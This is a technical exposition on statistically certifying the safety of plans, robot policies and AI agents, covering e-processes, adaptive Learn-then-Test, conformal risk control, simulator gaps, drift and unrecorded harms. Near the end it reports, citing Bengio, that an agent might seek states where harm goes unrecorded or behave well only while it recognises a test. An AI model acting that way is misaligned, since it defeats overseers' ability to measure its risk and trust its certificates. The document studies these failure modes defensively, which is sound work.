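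In a simulation by Feng, Pennello and colleagues, a developer tried 50 changes to an already optimal model, testing each on the same 100 cases. When a change passed, the developer pushed further in the same direction. Testing every change at the 10 percent level led to the approval of at least one harmful change in 75 percent of repetitions. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's ranking accuracy (the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect) had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. The corrected methods all kept the error rate at 10 percent.

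In another simulation, with 800 test cases and 15 changes that were mostly improvements, dividing the error level equally approved two changes on average, while passing it on approved 4.5. Two refinements that also use the similarity between successive models approved 5 and 5.5. One of them requires the developer to write down in advance how they would update the model if they had no test results to react to.

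### Noisy answers with Thresholdout

Some teams want numbers instead of a pass or a failure. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that gives numerical answers while limiting what they reveal. It holds the certification runs and has three settings: a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B. For each plan the search team submits, it takes these steps:

1. Compute the plan's harm rate on the search data and on the certification data.
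2. If the two rates differ by less than T, with some random noise added to the comparison, return the rate from the search data. The team then learns only that its own estimate has roughly held up.
3. If they differ by more, return the rate from the certification data plus random noise, and reduce B by one.
4. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has exponential tails. Its scale is σ for the rates in step 3 and larger for the comparison.

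The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect individuals in a database. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. For Thresholdout with n certification runs, ε is 2B/(σn). Anything the team computes from Thresholdout's answers, including its next plan, is equally private. No single certification run can therefore influence the plan much, and Dwork and colleagues prove that the measured harm rate of such a plan is close to its true risk.

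The number of plans Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with n, as long as few of them are overfitted to the search data. The number of overfitted plans, which use up B, can grow almost as fast as n². Hardt and Ullman, and separately Steinke and Ullman, proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution and adapts each question to earlier answers. Some algorithms can answer exponentially many, but they are too slow to be practical.

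Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on the simulated analyst from the previous section, whose classifier seemed 63 percent accurate on ordinary holdout data but was no better than guessing. With 10,000 holdout records and a threshold of 4 percentage points, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and gave a valid estimate. They then made 20 of the 10,000 attributes weakly informative, so that the best possible classifier was about 61 percent accurate. Using Thresholdout, the analyst found a good classifier without overfitting.

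These settings are unsuitable for a small harm budget. Because the threshold was 4 percentage points, Thresholdout would usually report a harm rate of 0 percent for a plan with no harms in the search data and a 3 percent harm rate in the certification data. The experiment also used less noise than the proof requires. With the proof's constants, a tolerance of one percentage point and 20 plans, Thresholdout needs about 2.3 billion certification runs when B is 20 and about 113 million when B is 1. The n² rate doesn't help here because it improves on the simpler bound only when B is in the tens of thousands.

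Feng, Pennello and colleagues likewise conclude that noise-based methods need too much data for many applications. Thresholdout may still be useful for guiding a search, where overfitting is a nuisance but the team does not need a proof. The team can then apply an ordinary test to the resulting plan, using 149 new runs.

### Evidence the operator can check at any time

An ordinary test needs a fixed number of runs, and extending it after a near miss raises the error rate. An e-process removes this restriction. It is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and changes after every run:

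E_t = E_(t−1) × (1 + b × (alpha − L_t)),

where L_t is the loss on run t, between 0 and 1, and b is a positive number no larger than 1/(1 − alpha). The operator certifies the plan if E ever reaches 1/delta, which is 20 at a 5 percent error level.

The formula can be read as a series of bets that the plan is safe. The bettor starts with one unit of money, gains a little on each harmless run and loses much more on each harmful one. If the plan's true risk r exceeds alpha, each run multiplies the money by 1 + b × (alpha − r) on average, which is less than 1, so no stopping rule can raise the expected money above 1. A bettor who stops on reaching 20 has an expected amount of at least 20 times the probability of getting there, so that probability is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality, and it covers all future runs at once. The operator can therefore check the results after every run, stop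 early or add more runs, and the error level remains 5 percent.

With b at 0.5, a harmless run multiplies the evidence by 1.01, so certification takes 302 runs if there are no harms. One harm multiplies it by 0.51, and the plan needs about 68 more harmless runs to make up for it. The choice of b trades speed against tolerance of harm:

| b | Factor after a harmless run | Factor after a harm | Harm-free runs needed | Extra runs to offset one harm |
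|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.005 | 0.755 | 601 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 302 | 68 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 152 | 198 |
| 1.0204 (the maximum) | 1.0204 | 0 | 149 | cannot recover |

At the maximum, a single harm reduces the evidence to zero for good, and the e-process becomes the 149-run clean-record test.

With b at 0.5, a plan with a true risk of 0.5 percent takes about 460 runs on average to certify, and a plan with a true risk of 1 percent takes about 960. The 500-run test fails to certify the first plan 11 percent of the time and the second more than half the time, whereas the e-process eventually certifies both. At a true risk of 1.5 percent, b = 0.5 is too large, so the evidence tends to shrink over time and certification depends on a lucky streak. With b at 0.25, that plan would take about 4,300 runs on average to certify.

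The operator doesn't know the true risk, but can change b from run to run as long as they set each value before the run it applies to. Farzaneh and Simeone describe rules that choose b from the average loss so far. A poor choice of b slows certification but does not make it less reliable.

### Adaptive Learn-then-Test

Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, use e-processes to test a list of candidates more efficiently. Ordinary Learn-then-Test runs every plan the planned number of times and then makes one decision. The adaptive version gives each plan on a fixed list its own e-process and repeats these steps:

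1. Choose which plan to run next, using all the results so far.
2. Run it and update its evidence.
3. Apply a multiple-testing procedure and certify the plans that pass. With the Bonferroni correction, a plan passes when its evidence reaches N/delta, where N is the number of plans on the list.
4. Stop when enough plans have passed or the runs are used up.

With 20 plans, a plan's evidence has to reach 400, which takes 603 harm-free runs if b is 0.5. Step 1 can use any rule to choose a plan, because another run of an unsafe plan reduces its expected evidence no matter why it was chosen. A common rule is to usually run the uncertified plan with the most evidence, and otherwise pick one at random. Unsafe plans soon have less evidence than the others, so they get few further runs. This is especially useful in live trials, where each run tests only one plan and can do real harm.

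Zecchin and colleagues tested 20 control policies for a simulated running robot over 5,000 rounds, at a 10 percent error level. The share of reliable policies that the method identified rose from 32 to 85 percent as they made the choice of policy depend more on earlier results.

Farzaneh and Simeone report a similar test on 20 settings for a wireless network scheduler, with 2,000 rounds and 200 repetitions. With family-wise error control, the adaptive version needed about 335 rounds to find half as many reliable settings as ordinary Learn-then-Test found by the end. With the looser false-discovery criterion, it needed about 150. These savings are partly due to a weak comparison. In both experiments, the ordinary version spread its runs at random over all 20 candidates, and in the robot test it also used p-values derived from e-processes instead of a test designed for a fixed sample.

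### A newly invented plan starts again

Adaptive Learn-then-Test can change which plans it runs, but the list of plans is fixed. Suppose an engineer studies the first 1,000 runs and writes a new plan that avoids every harm in them. Replaying those runs with the new plan would multiply the evidence for its safety by 1.01 a thousand times, to about 21,000, no matter how unsafe the plan was on other runs. The argument that the e-process is valid fails here because the engineer designed the plan to do well on those same runs.

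The new plan therefore needs its own e-process, which starts at 1 and counts only runs collected after the engineer froze the plan. It also needs its own share of delta, which the operator must reserve before testing begins. For example, the operator could give 2.5 percent to the original 20 plans and divide the other 2.5 percent among later plans, with the t-th new plan's share proportional to 1/t². With b at 0.5, each original plan would then need 672 harm-free runs instead of 603, and the first new plan would need 421.

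*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies this combination to AI agents that edit their own settings. Each successive edit gets a smaller share of one overall error level. The old and new versions run on the same batch of tasks with the same random seeds, so differences in task difficulty largely cancel out. Once the error level is used up, the agent keeps its current version.

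*PACE* (2026) also uses an e-process to decide which changes an agent should keep, but recommends a single test over a correction for the number of changes. In its experiments, with error levels from 1 to 10 percent and 20 to 80 development examples, the e-process always accepted the one real improvement and nothing else. Of the changes that a greedy rule accepted, 33 to 53 percent were false improvements. A method that spread the error level on a fixed schedule missed the real improvement at the 1 percent level.

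That is a reason to choose the schedule carefully, but not to drop the correction when a false certificate could cause harm. An e-process protects against stopping when the results happen to look good, but not against trying many plans. If 20 unsafe plans each have a 5 percent chance of being certified, the chance of at least one false certificate could still exceed 50 percent.

### Recalibrating with conformal risk control

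Conformal risk control (CRC) has no error level to divide among attempts. It needs new runs after a revision because tuning on the old ones breaks exchangeability. After each revision, the team should therefore freeze everything except the caution parameter, collect new calibration runs and choose the parameter's setting again. The old runs can then be used as search data.

At a 2 percent budget, recalibration takes at least 49 new runs. Twenty revisions with 499 runs each would take 9,980 runs. Even a minor revision can change both the risk scores and the harms the threshold has to prevent, so keeping the old threshold is not safe.

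Keeping only the least cautious of several calibrated versions introduces bias, even when each calibration uses new runs. The team can avoid this by choosing a version first, then calibrating it once more on new runs and accepting the resulting setting, however cautious it is.

### Choosing a procedure

The costs below are for a 2 percent budget, a 5 percent error level and up to 20 plans:

| Procedure | Harm-free runs needed | What the search can see | Main condition |
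|---|---|---|---|
| New runs, equal shares | 297 per attempt, at most 5,940 | Full logs after each test | Limit on attempts set in advance |
| New runs, shares proportional to 1/t² | 173 for the first attempt, 470 for the twentieth | Full logs after each test | Attempt counter never resets |
| One reserved set, retired at the first pass | 297 in total | Failures only, until retirement | No other information leaks |
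| Five reserved sets, four attempts each | 297 per set, at most 1,485 | Pass or fail, then full logs of each retired set | No leaks before retirement |
| Thresholdout, one-point tolerance | About 2.3 billion | Approximate harm rates | At most 20 overfitted plans |
| Adaptive Learn-then-Test, b = 0.5 | 603 for each certified plan | All results at any time | List of plans fixed in advance |

All of these procedures also assume that the runs are independent and come from the conditions in which the plan will operate.

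If a simulator can produce runs easily, it is best to test each revision on new runs, because the search can then use every failure. If runs are hard to obtain, a few reserved sets are a good compromise. One set is enough for a team that can diagnose failures from its search data alone. In live trials with people nearby, an e-process lets the operator abandon a dangerous plan after a few harms, or certify a good one early, without fixing the trial's length in advance.

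## What the certification data can and cannot represent

Testing a frozen plan on new runs corrects sampling error, which is the difference between the harm rate in a limited number of runs and the true rate of the process that produced them. It does not correct systematic error, which is the difference between that process and real use. A certificate therefore covers only the conditions of the certification runs, the harms the team measured, and the exact plan the team froze.

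Extra runs reduce sampling error, but when the simulator understates risk, they can make the test more likely to certify an unsafe plan. Suppose the risk limit is 2 percent, and a plan's risk is just over 2 percent in reality but only 1 percent in the simulator that supplies the certification runs. A test with an intended error level of 5 percent then certifies the plan 44 percent of the time with 500 runs, 79 percent of the time with 1,000 runs, and almost always with 5,000 runs.

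### How a search exploits a model's mistakes

Many planners search in a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the result of each action. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured what happens when such a search runs longer. The planner repeatedly sampled action sequences and moved towards those with the lowest predicted cost. After every round, the team ran the current plan in the task's own simulator, which stood in for reality.

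On a task of steering through a door between two rooms, the plans solved 56 percent of problems after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The team tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent.

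New runs in the same world model would not have exposed these failures. On the door task, the predicted cost separated failed plans from successful ones no better than chance. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a similar mistake, in which a model predicted that a robot arm would pick up a cube even when its grasp missed. Better search could not fix this, but retraining the model on the planner's actual failures helped. With one model, the success rate on the hard version of the task rose from 67 to 85 percent after the planner was retrained too.

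*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, on large sets of policies, a model puts at least one pair in the wrong order unless it ranks all the policies correctly or rates them all equally. This rules out a potentially harmless kind of error, in which the model merely fails to tell some policies apart. The theorem does not guarantee that a search will find a misordered pair, or that the difference will matter. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual results when its planner swung up a two-link pendulum, probably because it planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

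### From simulated risk to real risk

If the operator knows how far simulated runs can differ from real ones, a simulated certificate still limits the real risk. Let P_sim and P_real be the distributions of complete runs of the frozen plan in the simulator and in reality. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event:

TV = max over events A of |P_real(A) − P_sim(A)|.

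Harm is one such event, H, so

P_real(H) = P_sim(H) + (P_real(H) − P_sim(H)) ≤ P_sim(H) + TV.

The real risk is therefore at most the simulated risk plus the total variation distance. If the operator certifies a simulated risk of 2 percent and the distance is 5 percent, the real risk can be as high as 7 percent. It reaches that limit if 5 in every 100 real runs end in a kind of harm that the simulator always replaces with a safe run. For graded losses between 0 and B, the added term is B times this distance, as *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) proves.

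If the distance is 5 percent, no number of simulated runs can certify a real risk of 2 percent, because the real risk could still be 5 percent even if the simulated risk were zero. If the distance is 1 percent, the operator can certify a real risk of 2 percent by certifying a simulated risk of 1 percent, which takes 299 harm-free runs instead of the 149 needed for a simulated risk of 2 percent.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) make the same kind of adjustment in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* by adding an allowance to the Clopper–Pearson bound. Their allowance has to cover only the difference in failure probability between simulation and reality, which may be much smaller than the total variation distance. For example, simulated camera images may be easy to tell from real ones even when the robot collides equally often in both settings.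 They acknowledge that choosing the allowance may be hard.

Small errors also add up over a run. If the simulator's prediction at each step is within 0.1 percent of reality in total variation distance, the distance over 50 steps can reach 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9 percent.

An operator can estimate the gap by comparing the simulator with the real system at randomly chosen states and inputs and recording the largest discrepancy, as in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022). After 149 comparisons, the operator can be 95 percent confident that at least 98 percent of cases drawn the same way have a discrepancy no larger than the one recorded. But a planner does not choose cases at random, and its search may lead it to those with larger discrepancies. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) instead bounds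 the error as a function of state and input over the whole state space, with a stated probability. A planner could use such a bound to avoid regions where the simulator is inaccurate.

### Real trials, partial checks and independent models

The most direct way to remove the simulator's error is to run the certification test in the real world, but this takes time and the trials can do harm.

In the running example, simulations cannot reduce the number of real trials below 149 unless the operator assumes something about the simulator's accuracy. Without such an assumption, the simulator might miss exactly the harms that happen in reality and show no harm in any run, which would leave the real runs as the only useful evidence.

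Within that limit, simulators can make real trials more informative. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use an e-process in which a bank of simulators helps set the size of each bet. Only real outcomes count as evidence, so the result is valid however inaccurate the simulators are. In tests on synthetic data and real robots, their intervals for average performance were about 52 percent narrower than those of other methods, and about 32 percent narrower with at most 30 trials.

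SureSim, a method by Badithela and colleagues, runs the same scenarios in simulation and in reality and estimates the average difference. This works well if the difference is stable, but matching every real trial to a simulated one can be costly or impossible.

An operator may be unwilling to run a new plan before certifying it. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, test simulator-trained policies using real runs of an established safe policy. They reweight these runs much as conformal policy control does. The guarantee holds no matter how inaccurate the simulator is, but the method again needs a safe policy that varies its behaviour.

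Comparing independently built models is an easier check. If each of two models has a 20 percent chance of omitting a given hazard, and their errors are independent, there is only a 4 percent chance that both omit it. Models that share a physics engine, a map or training data are likely to share errors too. *SPiDR* (2025) uses the spread among simulated outcomes to bound the distance between simulated and real dynamics. This spread is useful only if the simulators differ in the ways that matter. If none of them includes wet floors, they will all give similar wrong predictions of how the robot brakes on one.

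### When conditions change after certification

Real certification runs can also become unrepresentative. Suppose a robot causes harm on 1 percent of deliveries on dry floors and 10 percent on wet ones. In autumn, when the team certifies it, 5 percent of deliveries are on wet floors and the true risk is 1.45 percent. In winter, 30 percent are on wet floors and the risk rises to 3.7 percent, although the robot and its risk on each type of floor are unchanged.

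For conformal risk control (CRC), Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

alpha + B × (TV_1 + ... + TV_n),

where TV_i is the distance between the distributions of calibration run i and the next run. The sum allows every calibration run to come from a different distribution, and it soon becomes useless. With 499 runs, each at a distance of 1 percent, it comes to 499 percent. But if all the calibration runs share one distribution and the next run is independent of them, the caution setting is fixed before the next run and the earlier argument applies. The limit is then alpha + B × TV, which is again 7 percent for a 2 percent budget and a distance of 5 percent.

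This bound can still be very loose. The distance between autumn and winter is 25 percent, so the bound on the risk would be more than 26 percent, while the actual risk is 3.7 percent.

A weighted version of CRC gives each calibration run a weight equal to how common its conditions are now divided by how common they were during calibration. For winter, that is 0.30/0.05 = 6 for a wet run and 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, for a dry one. The imaginary worst-case run gets the same weight as the delivery the robot is about to make. With 499 calibration runs, about 25 of them wet, a setting for a wet delivery passes only if it causes no harm on the wet runs and at most five harms on the dry ones. Ordinary CRC would allow nine harms across all the runs, wet or dry.

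The method controls the average winter risk if three conditions hold:

- the operator knows the weights;
- the harm rate in each condition has not changed;
- every condition that now occurs could also have occurred during calibration.

Weighting cannot correct for ice if the robot never encountered ice in the certification data. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest estimating unknown weights from new cases that lack harm labels, but leave a full study of this to later work. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026), which extends CRC to data that keep arriving, also assumes the weights are known.

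Large weights reduce the information that the held-out data provide. In the winter example, the 499 runs provide about as much information as 215 equally weighted ones. For losses that can rise with caution, Aldirawi and colleagues show that the correction grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. With 100 settings and 10,000 runs, a maximum weight of 6 raises their correction from 1.8 to 10.7 percentage points. If the weights are estimates, their average error also adds to the possible risk.

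### ToolChain-CRC: drift in an agent's documents and tools

AI agents that look up documents and call software tools are especially exposed to changing conditions, because others can change those documents and tools at any time. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) calibrates a rule for either accepting an agent's run or intervening, for example by asking a person. It treats a complete run as one unit, so the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way.

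Each step j gets a risk score S_j between 0 and 1, based for example on how well a document supports the answer. The score for the run is

S = 1 − (1 − S_1) × (1 − S_2) × ... × (1 − S_T).

Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 give a run score of about 0.35. The system accepts a run if its score is below a threshold, and the loss is 1 if any step in an accepted run failed. Checking only the final answer can miss an earlier failure, such as a confident answer that the retrieved document does not support.

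To handle drift, the method gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble current ones. It then tightens the risk limit by

√(ln(m/delta) / (2 × n_eff)),

where m is the number of candidate thresholds and n_eff is the effective sample size, (w_1 + ... + w_n)² / (w_1² + ... + w_n²). The resulting theorem limits the current risk to alpha plus a drift term, the distance between current and weighted calibration runs multiplied by a constant L. It assumes that runs with similar features have similar risks. Opoku and Banahene estimate both parts of the drift term and treat the result as a warning, not as an exact guarantee. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026), a related method for language models, likewise describes its drift bound as "not a computable certificate".

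In the most realistic test of ToolChain-CRC, an agent answered questions from public text passages and sometimes used a counting tool. Halfway through, the researchers made retrieval harder and added more tool tasks. The target was for no more than 8 percent of tasks to be accepted and fail. After the change, the failure rate was 35.5 percent for calibration on the final answer alone, 22.9 percent for whole-run calibration without drift weights, and 5.5 percent for ToolChain-CRC.

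ToolChain-CRC met the target mainly by intervening on 86.4 percent of the tasks. The 5.5 percent is the share of all runs that were both accepted and failed, so about 40 percent of the accepted runs failed. The result does not follow from the theorem either, because the average effective sample size was about 321, and at a 5 percent error level the tightening alone would exceed the 8 percent target with as few as four candidate thresholds. In a separate test on simulated tasks, the typical estimated drift margin was 67.5 percentage points. The experiments support calibrating on whole runs and recognising drift, but they provide little evidence that an agent can remain both safe and useful after a large change.

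### Many runs in few environments

Repeated trials in one place reveal little about other places. Suppose 5 percent of warehouses have glass doors that the robot cannot see, and it causes harm on 40 percent of its runs there and on none elsewhere. Its average risk across warehouses is 2 percent. The chance that it passes the 500-run test, which allows four harms, depends on how many randomly chosen warehouses supply the runs:

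| Warehouses | Runs in each | Effective sample size | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.8% |
| 50 | 10 | 111 | 22% |
| 5 | 100 | 13 | 77% |
| 1 | 500 | 2.6 | 95% |

The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would estimate the average risk equally precisely. For n runs in groups of g, it is

n / (1 + (g − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same group, about 0.39 here. The operator cannot simply put this number into the binomial test, because the harms still come in clusters. A simple valid method is to use one run from each of 149 warehouses.

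Another method is to make the same number of runs in each warehouse and record only whether any of them ended in harm. The certificate then bounds the chance that a new warehouse has at least one harm in that many runs. Both methods are slow if each new site takes days to set up. An operator who will use the robot in only one warehouse doesn't need other sites, but the same problem arises if all the test runs take place on one day.

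### Harms that the measure misses

A certificate limits only the harm that the measure records. If the measure records a share s of all harms and raises no false alarms, the true risk is the recorded risk divided by s. A certified limit of 2 percent therefore allows a true risk of 4 percent if the measure misses half of all harms, and 20 percent if it misses nine in ten.

With a false-alarm rate f, the recorded rate q and the true risk r are related by

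q = s × r + f × (1 − r), so r = (q − f) / (s − f).

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds a test on this idea for language models graded by an imperfect judge. It estimates the judge's error rates from a smaller set of correctly labeled answers. Suppose an audit finds that a robot's sensors recorded 45 of 50 known collisions. The operator can be 95 percent confident that the sensors record at least 80 percent of collisions, so a limit of 2 percent on recorded collisions becomes a limit of 2.5 percent on actual collisions. The audit and the certification test each have a 5 percent error level, and these add up to 10 percent unless the operator divides a total of 5 percent between them. At a true risk of 2 percent, collecting 50 collisions would take about 2,500 runs.

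A search makes this problem worse because it favors plans whose harms go unrecorded. Suppose a plan has a true risk of 5 percent, but the camera misses four out of five of its collisions because they happen behind a shelf. Its recorded risk is 1 percent, so the search will select it over a plan with a true risk of 1.5 percent and no hidden harms. An audit based on other plans' collisions would not reveal how many of this plan's collisions go unrecorded. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent might even seek out states where harm occurs but the system does not record it. Opoku and Banahene write that if the risk score is poor, the conformal layer will "faithfully control the wrong quantity".

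### How defenders of certificates respond

Defenders of these methods accept that a certificate depends on its assumptions. Opoku and Banahene argue that once conditions have drifted, no method can certify the same risk without an assumption about how the old data relate to the new. They recommend recalibrating periodically and, when drift is large, abstaining or using human review more often until new data are available.

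Regular recertification limits how long a certificate can stay out of date. The operator repeats the test on new runs from current conditions and withdraws the plan if the plan fails. As with revised plans, the tests have to share one error level. If the t-th test gets a share proportional to 1/t², the fourth test needs 311 harm-free runs. Tangri and Calliess use the same principle to cover an unlimited series of policy updates.

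Conditions can change soon after a test, so an operator may also want an alarm that runs continuously. ToolChain-CRC includes one, built like an e-process whose evidence grows after harms instead of after safe runs. For a 2 percent budget, one such alarm multiplies the evidence by 0.95 after a safe run and by 3.45 after a harm, and goes off when the evidence reaches 20. If the true risk stays at or below 2 percent, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent, however long the robot operates. If the risk jumps to 7 percent at the start, the alarm takes about 90 deliveries on average to go off, and about six harms will have occurred by then.

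For harms that are hard to detect, the team can use a conservative measure, such as counting every time the robot passes within half a metre of a person. If no collision can happen without such a near miss, and the sensors reliably record near misses, a 2 percent limit on near misses also limits collisions to 2 percent. But a plan with a collision risk of 0.5 percent and a near-miss rate of 3 percent will usually fail certification. The team can instead lower the limit on recorded harm. If it is sure that its measure catches at least half of all harms, certifying a recorded risk of at most 1 percent is enough to certify a true risk of at most 2 percent.

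Another response is to supplement tests with checks during use. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls tests "spot checks" and warns that an AI system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. He proposes adding a verifier, like the one in guaranteed-safe AI, to check each action before the AI takes it. But the verifier has to learn to estimate harm, and Bengio lists correcting for its errors as an unsolved problem.
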